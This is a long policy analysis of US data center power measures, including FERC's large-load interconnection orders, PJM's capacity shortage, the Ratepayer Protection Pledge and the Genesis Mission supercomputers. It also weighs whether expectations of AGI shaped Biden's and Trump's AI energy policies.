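| Power plant on the same site | Clear terms for sharing one grid connection | It pays for the grid services it uses |
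| Flexible service | Interruptible power during upgrades, or a fixed limit on grid power | It could open before the upgrades are finished |
| Power plant nearby | A study of the plant and the data center together | Its power plant could connect sooner |

Some regions had already started. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, offers large loads interruptible service for up to seven years. The same day, FERC set the terms for three new services in PJM for data centers beside power plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). Under one of them, a 500 MW data center with a 400 MW plant might contract for 100 MW from the grid. PJM would then plan for 100 MW instead of 500, but the data center would have to cut its use sharply if its plant failed.

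FERC said the orders were critical to "leading the global race on artificial intelligence", to the innovation economy and to bringing factories back. Like Wright's request, FERC's announcement combines an argument about the AI race with an economic one, and it doesn't mention AGI. The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the orders on similar grounds and added that they would help keep Trump's promise to protect electricity customers.

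Energy analysts thought FERC had shielded itself from lawsuits over its authority, at least for now, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026). Limiting that legal risk meant a narrower reform. The orders don't cover regions without a grid operator, including most of the Southeast, although FERC kept Wright's proposal open for possible use there. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to act, as Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

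### PJM's shortage and its rejected plan

PJM needed new power plants as well as new rules. In January 2026 the White House and state governors asked it to hold a special "backstop" auction for new capacity by September. PJM first aimed for March 2027, which left FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, "a bit perplexed" (E&E News, *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking*, 2026). It then moved the start to September 30. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026).

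By November, PJM might have needed to buy as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies attributed this to utilities' lower forecasts of large loads. The shortage is small compared with total supply and demand, so a modest change in the forecast can remove most of it. This makes it hard to know how many plants customers should pay for, especially when some connection requests are duplicates.

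PJM's market monitor, an independent watchdog, wanted large loads such as data centers to wait in a queue until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. PJM's board preferred to let them connect before then if they brought their own capacity or accepted power cuts, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. Under the board's plan, data centers without new supply would lose power first in a shortage.

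On October 9, FERC rejected most of this plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It kept two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). FERC had itself suggested interruptible service in June, but in its version the data center would choose it as a cheaper or quicker kind of transmission service. Under PJM's plan, PJM would have decided which customers lost power because of a shortage of power plants, and states regard having enough plants as their responsibility.

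No federal rule therefore requires data centers in PJM to lose power before other customers, but they have also lost a possible way to connect early. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) noted that the states now have to decide much of this. Until they do, households may share the risk of a shortage that new data centers helped to cause.

### The November filings

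All six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19 (Gayed 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*). PJM wants to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information on costs (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

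John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large companies that buy power, expects PJM's joint queue to slow down both power plants and large customers (Miller, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, 2026). That is plausible, because one big data center that drops out of a joint study can change the results for everyone else. But there is a reason to study them together, since the upgrades a plant needs depend on whether a large customer is nearby. One year would also be much shorter than the 55-month median wait for plants, although that median covers the whole wait, and the lines would still have to be built after a faster study.

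FERC normally has 60 days to act on proposals like these, so it could decide in January 2027. If PJM then took applications in the spring, its first joint study would end in 2028, and construction would follow. Data centers that accept interruptible power might open sooner, but most of the benefit would come too late for someone who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

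On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need, including capacity they reserve but don't use. Anthropic did not sign, though it had made a similar promise.

The pledge had a gap because utilities and state regulators, not technology companies, set household electricity rates (Stanciuc, *The White House’s next AI energy pledge targets the utilities*, 2026). On July 23 the White House added about 200 more signatories, including utilities, data center developers, cooperatives and states (Merino, *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*, 2026). Some of the new signatories can change what people pay, but the pledge is voluntary for them, as it is for the technology companies.

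A promise becomes enforceable when a regulator or a contract requires it. The minimum payments that FERC suggested in June would do this for transmission costs, and state regulators can set similar terms for local service. Even a company that keeps its promise can raise other people's bills if its data center opens before its new power plant.

### How much have data centers raised bills?

The best evidence of higher bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions. The price for most of the region rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $270 for 2025–26 and $333 for 2027–28. PJM's market monitor calculated what the last three auctions, held between July 2024 and December 2025, would have cost without existing and expected data centers. It attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total to those data centers.

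That is about $115 per person per year if spread evenly over three years and PJM's 67 million people. Households pay less directly, because businesses, including data centers, pay part of it. Plant closures and stricter rules for counting capacity also raised prices, but the monitor's comparison is meant to isolate the effect of data centers.

National data from earlier years show the opposite pattern. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. Where electricity use grew by 10%, prices tended to be about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower than they would otherwise have been, which saves about $60 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The likely reason is that poles, wires and existing plants cost about the same regardless of how much electricity is sold, so each customer pays a smaller share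 when sales grow.

The two findings are compatible because a new data center can lower bills where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't. The comparison of states covers growth in demand from all sources, mostly before gigawatt campuses existed, so it is weak evidence about a region as short of power as PJM. Data centers have probably raised bills substantially in PJM, but PJM's figures are not a good guide to the whole country.

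### Local opposition

Higher bills are only one reason people oppose data centers, and the pledge doesn't address most of the others, such as noise and the loss of farmland. Polls show that opposition has grown, and voters passed dozens of local pauses and restrictions in November 2026.

FERC can make a grid operator study a connection faster, but it can't rezone land or issue a state environmental permit. On June 18, FERC ordered six grid operators, including New York's, to act. Less than four weeks later, New York's governor paused permits for the largest data centers, so a developer of one there could get a quick answer on its grid connection and still be unable to build.

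## National-laboratory supercomputers and the Genesis Mission

Most of the federal measures help private companies build data centers, but the Department of Energy is also adding AI computers for researchers at its own laboratories. It announced four large computers in October 2025. A month later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research by combining such machines with the laboratories' data and experiments. By early December 2026 one of the four was running, and the department had chosen 297 research projects.

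### Four new machines

| Machine | Laboratory | Main companies | AI chips | Promised for | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Over 4,000 from AMD | Early 2026 | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | AMD; number not announced | 2028 | Due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne, near Chicago | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 from Nvidia | 2026 | Probably not open yet |
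| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 from Nvidia | No date | Planned |

Discovery is the most conventional of the four. Oak Ridge has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and each of the last four was the world's fastest in its time, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD, and HPE to Deliver DOE's Newest AI Supercomputers* (2025). The department bought Discovery, the next in the series, through a competition.

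Lux was the first example of a different arrangement, in which the department and the companies both invest and then share the computing. The department expected this to cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). That announcement mentions a competition only for Discovery and doesn't explain how officials picked AMD for Lux. The two Argonne machines also follow the shared model, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* doesn't explain the choice of Nvidia and Oracle either.

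Lux and Discovery together involve more than $1 billion of public and private money. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, based on a Reuters report, reports that the companies are paying for the hardware and software while Oak Ridge hosts the machines. The department describes both public and private investment, so taxpayers are probably paying for some of the equipment. The October announcements did not specify how the funding is split or who owns Lux's hardware.

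Oak Ridge National Laboratory runs Lux for the Department of Energy and reserves half of the supercomputer's time for the Genesis Mission. The other half is for paying users, public or private, and AMD uses some of that time for its own development and testing. A paying user has to buy enough time to run about 320 chips continuously for six months, which excludes most small companies.

Lux missed the department's promised date of early 2026, but the department now counts it as a success because it came online in less than a year. In November it entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place.

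Sources conflict on the status of Argonne's two machines, Equinox and Solstice. *Energy Secretary and NVIDIA Exec Detail 'Genesis Mission'*, a repost of an Nvidia blog, describes Equinox as "already coming online" and says Solstice will use a newer generation of Nvidia chips. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated web page, says both are "in the planning stages". The department's summary of the mission's first year lists only one new supercomputer, Lux, so Equinox had probably not opened by late November 2026.

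Solstice would draw 200 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt*. It would cost about $11 billion at Stargate's expected cost per gigawatt. That may be why Argonne has looked for private investors to pay for most of a center that size.

### Could they train a frontier model?

The speeds that laboratories and chip companies advertise are easy to misread because they depend on the precision of the calculations. Scientific simulations usually need numbers with 64 binary digits, or bits, while AI can use eight or even four, which chips process much faster. Lux can do at most 317 quadrillion calculations a second for simulation but 20 quintillion for AI training, about 63 times as many. The Top500 ranks machines on 64-bit calculations, so Lux's 14th place is a poor guide to its AI performance.

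Counting chips gives a better idea. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, at least 25 times as many as Lux would have if it had exactly 4,000. Suppose the chips are about equally fast and OpenAI's run took three months. Lux would then need:

3 months × 25 = 75 months

That is more than six years, or over 12 if the work could use only the Genesis Mission's half of the machine. Lux is much better suited to running models, adapting existing ones and training small ones for particular sciences. If the 297 Genesis projects divided the mission's half of Lux equally, each would get the equivalent of about five GPUs running all year. Many will use other machines instead, but spreading computing across these projects is still very different from concentrating it on one large model.

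Solstice would have about as many GPUs as OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, so it could probably train a model close to the best of 2026. Argonne expects researchers to use Solstice and Equinox to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science".

By the time Solstice opens, training the best models will probably take more power than it has. If GPT-6 Astra's training run drew 150 MW in 2026, a leading run in 2028 would draw about 730 MW on Epoch AI's trend, in which power use grows 2.2-fold each year. The computers at Musk's Colossus 2 already draw six times Solstice's planned total. A developer also needs experienced staff, suitable data and most of the cluster for weeks or months at a time, but a national laboratory normally divides its machines among many research groups.

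### What the Genesis order sets up

Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform would give researchers access to supercomputers and cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, simulation tools, AI agents and automated laboratories.

An invented example shows how the parts might work together. A team wants a metal that can survive inside a fusion reactor:

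1. An AI model trained on decades of laboratory measurements suggests 10,000 alloys.
2. A supercomputer simulates the most promising few hundred.
3. A robotic laboratory makes and tests the best ten.
4. An AI agent compares the results with the predictions and plans the next round.
5. The new measurements go into the shared data, so other teams can use them.

Laboratories could already carry out most of these steps separately. The platform is supposed to connect them, which requires common data formats, security rules and agreements on who owns a discovery. The order covers all three and also requires strict vetting of outside users.

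The Secretary had to list at least 20 scientific challenges, covering manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. The order sets these deadlines:

| Due | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 challenges | 26 challenges, later 33 |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify available computing | Internal task |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more | Internal task |
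| July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories | Internal task |
| August 21, 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Promised for 2026; unclear whether officials met the date |
| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president on the first year | Department published a summary of results that day |

The internal tasks are hard to check from outside. As the deadlines approached, an official promised to deliver the goals "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, who leads the mission, told FedScoop that it would present a "minimum viable product" in 2026, though he hadn't settled the format. For the August deadline, the order only required the Secretary to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if there was money for it.

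### Money and early results

In seven places, Trump's order makes its instructions depend on available funding. Gil said in June 2026 that the mission would last only if Congress spent more on research and passed a law making the program permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

A month later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced the largest federal figure, more than $5 billion in commitments, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). These commitments aren't necessarily new money from Congress, and agencies may be drawing on their existing research budgets.

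That possibility has caused a dispute. Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress who is enthusiastic about the mission, had earlier warned that cuts to the department would harm it. She pointed out that the administration had proposed cutting the budget of the department's Office of Science by 7% for fiscal year 2026, the American Institute of Physics reported.

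Companies have also contributed, mostly in services. The Department of Energy (2026) put partners' commitments at over $800 million in July, and by November they had grown to $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing. Microsoft, for example, pledged $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and other support. Credits usually cost a company less than their stated value, so the $2.5 billion probably overstates the partners' costs.

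In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for projects on 21 of the challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, according to *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). It selected 278 projects in July and had 297 by October. If the 297 projects shared the whole $293 million, each would get just under $1 million on average.

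Two of the larger projects address delays that also hold up power for data centers. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a group of 32 partners that will apply AI to designing, licensing and building reactors. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, GridFM 2.0 is intended to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. That could shorten the studies utilities do before connecting a large customer, but it would not speed up transformer deliveries.

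It is too early to judge the science because the first projects are a few months old. The department's best evidence of progress so far is the number of projects, partners and submissions. Those counts show that officials organized the program quickly, but they don't measure the productivity of American research, which the program aims to double within a decade.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

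In the order, Trump calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. He notes that the Department of Energy and its laboratories grew out of that wartime project. Officials have made the same comparison for other AI policies, including the policy of putting private data centers on the department's land.

The Genesis Mission's resemblance to the Manhattan Project is mostly institutional. The Manhattan Project had one main product, and the government paid for and owned the factories that made its materials. It cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money, compared with the $5 billion that Kratsios announced. The Genesis Mission has 33 challenges, ranging from the causes of chronic disease to faster design of weapons, and a consortium of more than 340 members. GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission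 Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying the government is "not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them. A government trying to repeat the Manhattan Project with AI would probably want to design and build those machines itself.

The order cites "a race for global technology dominance" as the reason for urgency but doesn't name China. It also doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, which could be very useful even if they fall well short of AGI.

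The goal of doubling productivity in ten years also seems modest for people who expect AGI soon. Gil has spoken of a future in which research moves a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The two figures can be consistent if AI speeds up only part of the work. If half of a project goes 100 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project goes:

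1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98 times faster

AGI should also be able to help with much of the other half. Gil's other goals don't depend on AGI either. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that they include error-correcting quantum computers by 2028, commercial fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

By late 2026 the department was using the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" where it had previously used "AI". This seems to be only a change of label. The department's anniversary summary describes the 2025 order as an effort to harness SI, although the order refers only to artificial intelligence, and Oak Ridge now lists an "SI training" speed for an ordinary AMD chip.

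### A government AGI project or ordinary laboratory computing?

The mission can reasonably be seen as a first step toward a government AGI project. The order calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development" and in the use of AI, and puts federal data, large computers and AI agents on one secure platform. The platform will run on both classified and open systems, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. Solstice would add a cluster the size of the one that trained GPT-6 Astra. A future president who wanted the government to build its own advanced AI would have much more to start with than in 2024.

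The Genesis Mission seems more a continuation of the laboratories' earlier work than a break from it. The laboratories have bought leading supercomputers for decades, and they were using AI and simulation together to look for antibodies during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific*. The new money is spread over hundreds of projects. The financing has changed most, because companies now help pay for some of the machines and get computing time in return.

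An AGI project would need a large team with its own budget and exclusive use of a supercomputer like Solstice for months at a time. Neither the order nor the partnership announcements provide for such a project. The department could still use Solstice for one after the machine opens, but it would probably need the agreement of the companies that share it.

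## Did expectations of AGI drive these policies?

The Genesis Mission isn't an AGI project, but officials who expected AGI soon might still have supported it and the rest of the data center policy. Their beliefs alone wouldn't show why they adopted a measure. Better evidence comes from the wording of the measures, what officials said about them, and whether policy changed when AGI forecasts did.

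### The wording of the measures

None of the main orders mentions AGI or superintelligence, and none gives a date by which AI should reach a particular level of ability.

| Measure | AGI or superintelligence named | Dated AI capability | Earliest expected power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's federal land order, January 2025 | No | No | End of 2027 (target) |
| National energy emergency, January 2025 | No | No | No date |
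| Coal and grid orders, April 2025 | No | No | At once, from existing plants |
| Four nuclear orders, May 2025 | No | No | 2026–27 from restarts; 2034 or later from large reactors |
| Permitting order, July 2025 | No | No | No date |
| Energy Department sites (announcements) | No | No | 2028 |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | No | No | None; it adds computers |
| FERC's large-load orders, June 2026 (announcement) | No | No | After 2028 in PJM; sooner if interruptible |

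The absence of the term "AGI" proves little, because it has no agreed meaning and lawyers have good reason to keep such a term out of an order that agencies must apply. The absence of any forecast is better evidence that AGI timelines didn't set the deadlines, since officials could have given one in other words, as Anthropic did when it told the White House that "powerful AI" might emerge by late 2026 or 2027. The dates for power supply range from "at once" to the late 2030s, so they don't suggest a shared forecast either.

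References to competition are much easier to find than references to AGI. Besides the orders already described, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, says the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It also says the country is in "the earliest days of this technological revolution", which fits a long contest better than one that AGI might settle by 2028. The July 2025 permitting order is an exception. In the White House text, Trump promises to take the United States "further into the lead" but doesn't name China or any other rival.

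Officials can easily appeal to competition with China because almost no one in Washington argues that the United States should fall behind. The frequency of these appeals shows what officials thought would persuade people, but officials may have had other reasons for supporting the policies.

### What Biden's officials said

The best evidence that AGI expectations reached the White House comes from Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI. In a March 2025 New York Times interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Buchanan said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming". He said it would arrive after Biden left office, and that the next administration would have to deal with it for the sake of national security and the economy. Buchanan defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. He expected something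 like it within about four years, though he wasn't sure AI would quite reach that level.

A senior adviser expected something close to AGI during the next presidential term and saw the administration's work as preparation for it. But he was describing Biden's AI policy as a whole, which also included export controls and safety testing. He didn't say that his expectations had set the terms or dates of the federal land order. Klein complained in the interview that people in these conversations predict an enormous change within two or three years and then struggle to say what the government should do about it.

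Benjamin Della Rocca, who led the drafting of the order, gave a different explanation. He told ChinaTalk that leadership in AI would increasingly depend on where companies could build it fastest, and that the United States would need gigawatt training sites to keep its lead, "assuming the current paradigm of AI training continues". That condition makes his argument a projection of computing needs, and it leaves open what the resulting models could do. He also said nuclear power was unlikely to help with the shortages of the late 2020s, which shows he had that period in mind.

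National security adviser Jake Sullivan had made a similar argument in October 2024, warning that without tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power in the next few years, "we risk falling behind". Gregory Allen quoted him in *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a Center for Strategic and International Studies podcast recorded the day Biden signed the order. Allen thought the administration was also using AI to speed up the move to clean energy, because companies were about to spend some $300 billion and officials wanted part of that money to pay for clean power.

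The podcast's other host asked whether the order amounted to the AI Manhattan Project that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had called for. In November 2024 the commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, had proposed that the government fund a program to race to AGI. Allen replied that the order involved no government spending and was meant to make private investment easier. Biden's officials therefore had an AGI proposal available and did something much more limited.

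### What Trump's officials said

Trump's officials have talked about a race with China far more than about AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has promised to win "the AI race" and compared the data center program to the Manhattan Project, without saying what AI would be able to do or when. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told senators at his confirmation hearing in January 2025 that the country would lose the AI arms race to China without more round-the-clock power. This argument for coal, gas and nuclear plants does not depend on when AGI arrives.

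David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued that AGI was not imminent. In August 2025 he wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models had similar abilities and none was pulling far ahead. He had stood beside Trump a few weeks earlier to promote the Action Plan and the permitting order. It seems unlikely that he was privately promoting them as preparation for AGI in 2027.

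Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke to the United Nations Security Council in September 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, he stressed economic growth, scientific discovery and competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might hold innovation back.

These public statements may not reveal officials' actual reasons, because officials choose them to win support. "AGI by 2028" would frighten some voters and sound absurd to others, so an official who expected it might not say so. Sacks's post is more informative than most because he gave an opinion about AGI itself.

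### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already in use for AI far beyond human ability. A reader could easily take the new name as an official finding that such AI exists or soon will.

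The order's definition doesn't support that reading, because SI covers whatever federal law already calls AI, namely a machine-based system that pursues goals set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. This includes programs that recommend films. Trump's January 2025 order on AI dominance uses the same definition (Federal Register, 2025). Wiley's guide, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), explains that the SI order changes the government's vocabulary but not which technologies the law covers. Existing regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are.

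Trump objected mainly to the word "artificial". He told the UN General Assembly that it makes intelligence sound fake, then added, "It's not fake. It's actually amazing" (Schwartz, 2026, *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*). He then polled his followers on Truth Social. More than 50,000 voted, and 65% preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). He signed the order about a week after the speech.

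In the order, Trump wrote that today's best AI systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used, and that as they improve they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". This describes present systems and a general direction, but it includes no forecast that an official could use to decide when a power plant should be ready.

Trump also gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of SI. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the proposal had to cover possible changes to existing laws that refer to AI. No proposal had become public by early December, though Kratsios may have delivered one privately. If he proposes a real threshold, such as AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, officials' use of the term would start to reveal something about what they believe. Ted Lieu, a Democratic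 congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve the term for models at or near that level.

For now, agencies use the new term inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms in use at the State Department and the Department of Energy. The Energy Department announced new Genesis awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), the Pentagon launched a project under the old term the day after the order, and the Federal Trade Commission wrote "superintelligence" as one word.

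An official who writes "SI" may be following instructions rather than expressing a belief about superintelligence, and Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of "AI" in an interview four days after the order doesn't show that he is skeptical of superintelligence. A repeat of the word search on documents from after September 2026 would need to look for claims about what AI will be able to do by a given date, whichever term the documents use.

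### Did policy follow the forecasts?

Officials did not very clearly become more hurried when AGI seemed closer, or less hurried when it seemed further away. Both should have happened if AGI timelines were driving the policy.

The administration didn't slow down after Sacks, one of its advisers, dismissed the idea of a rapid takeoff in an August 2025 post. Over the next four months, it invited proposals for data centers on Energy Department land, asked FERC for a rule on large loads and launched the Genesis Mission. Some of this work was already under way, so his post may not have been enough to change it. But the continued activity suggests that the administration's hurry didn't depend on a belief that AGI was imminent.

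In 2026 some forecasters, notably Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, began to expect AGI much sooner. Officials following such forecasts should have put more effort into power that could arrive by 2028. Instead, FERC let Wright's April deadline pass, and the Energy Department chose a campus at Paducah that will be finished in 2031. Officials also kept delaying wind and solar projects until November, when they relented around the time of a deal in Congress in which Democrats demanded protection for approved projects. The deal probably explains the timing better than any AI forecast.

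Security policy did change in June 2026, when Trump signed an order on hardening government systems against AI-enabled attacks and working with AI developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Trump had rejected an earlier draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The final version was weaker and made cooperation voluntary, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The worry was about cyberattack abilities that models already had or would soon have, so even this order can be explained without a belief in AGI.

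Expecting AGI soon doesn't always make people want more data centers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that by September 2026, people in both industry and government were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI. The bill's two sponsors, Casar and Sanders, take superintelligence seriously enough to want to outlaw it. So expecting AGI sooner could lead one official to speed up construction and another to stop it. If both kinds of official influenced policy, their reactions might partly cancel out, and the policy record would look much as it does.

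Biden's order can't be judged this way because his term ended less than five months after the White House meeting with AI companies, too soon to see how his officials would react to new forecasts.

### What the rival explanations predict

Officials had several other reasons to want data centers, and most of the measures fit more than one reason. A prediction is therefore useful only if it helps distinguish one reason from the others.

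| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Deadlines follow AI forecasts, and any fast power source is welcome | No deadline tied to a forecast; both presidents restricted some fuels |
| Rivalry with China | Officials keep advanced chips and models from China even at a cost to US companies | Biden largely did; Trump allowed some chip sales |
| Energy politics | Favored fuels change with the president | They did |
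| Investment and growth | Large investments get help whether or not they advance frontier AI | Trump's permitting order does this |
| Company lobbying | Companies get favors, and conditions they dislike disappear | Mostly, with some refusals |
| Existing AI services | Help goes to sites for running models, and demand lasts even if models stop improving | First part true under Trump; second part untested |

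Competition with China helps explain why both administrations wanted data centers built in the United States, but it explains less about their other choices. The day before Biden signed the federal land order, his administration issued an export rule that made it harder to build AI data centers abroad. Allen explained on the CSIS podcast that the two measures together pushed companies to build in the United States. Trump dropped the export rule and in December 2025 said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Someone whose main aim was to stay ahead of China in AI would probably have refused. Trump may have thought the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but they are also consistent with wanting to help a large US company make money.

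Energy politics best explains the choice of fuels. Biden required clean power, and Trump held back wind and solar, as the fuel-choice test showed. According to Heatmap, Trump's April 2025 coal orders also gave some plants two more years to comply with air quality rules and directed the Energy Department to consider classing metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel and has no use in data centers, as a critical mineral.

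The growth explanation fits the July 2025 permitting order well, because the order can help a large factory whether or not its products go to a leading AI developer. But growth can't explain why Trump's officials obstructed wind and solar farms, which are also large private investments.

Lobbying explains why Trump's order offers loans and tax incentives and drops Biden's lease conditions. But the companies didn't get everything they wanted. Trump gave their turbine orders no priority and pressed them to promise to pay for their own power, which some had already offered to do. The match between the companies' requests and Trump's policies is also weaker evidence of their influence where he already wanted what they asked for. For example, Anthropic advised in July 2025 that the executive branch could remove the main obstacles without new authority from Congress, but Trump needed little persuading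 to use executive orders.

Ordinary chatbot use can't account for what the companies requested. Suppose each of OpenAI's 800 million weekly users in October 2025 had sent 20 queries every day, at the company's estimate of 0.34 watt-hours each:

800 million × 20 × 0.34 watt-hours = 5.4 gigawatt-hours a day

5.4 gigawatt-hours ÷ 24 hours = 0.23 GW

OpenAI was then seeking 10 GW through Stargate alone. Video, coding agents and longer reasoning use far more electricity than a short answer, and the number of users was growing. Even with that growth in demand, the company must have been planning for much more useful AI, much larger training runs, or both. OpenAI could have made such plans without expecting AGI, but only if it believed that AI would keep improving quickly.

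### AGI as a cause of Biden's policy

Biden's order seems to have been written by people who expected something close to AGI. The clearest evidence is its focus on frontier training and its terms on model security and evaluation. Full operation by the end of 2027 would also have been just in time for the systems Buchanan expected during the next presidential term. His interview shows that at least one senior official connected Biden's AI policy with the arrival of such systems.

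There is a case that AGI expectations did not drive the order. Della Rocca and his colleague Tarun Chhabra said its dates were based on the size of future training runs, which Chhabra expected to need up to 5 GW of power by around 2028. The order's clean-power requirement would have delayed the largest projects. Officials who thought that missing 2028 would be a historic disaster would have been more willing to waive that requirement. The security conditions also make sense even if the next models are not AGI and are only better at cyberattacks.

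How far AGI expectations drove these policies depends largely on whether a forecast of 5 GW training runs counts as an AGI forecast. Companies planned runs of that size because they expected larger runs to produce much more capable models, and several of their leaders expected the result to be AGI. An official who accepted the 5 GW figure was therefore relying partly on the companies' optimism, perhaps without sharing it. But a company might also spend billions on a training run just to have a better product than its rivals. The forecast is evidence that companies expected rapid progress, but AGI was only one of the outcomes that would justify runs of that size.

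AGI expectations probably contributed to Biden's order, especially to its focus on frontier training and its security terms. There is much less reason to think they determined its deadlines, because an administration that had not considered AGI could well have set similar ones if the same companies had asked for the same amount of power.

### AGI as a cause of Trump's policy

The case that expectations of AGI drove Trump's policies starts with what business leaders told him. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Sam Altman of OpenAI both raised AGI with him at the Stargate launch, and within two months Anthropic sent the White House a forecast that included a date. Among the measures that followed, the order to have an advanced reactor running at an Energy Department site by November 2027 fits those expectations best. The Genesis Mission also gives the government computers and data that would be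 valuable if AGI arrived. Trump has since said that AI should be called "super."

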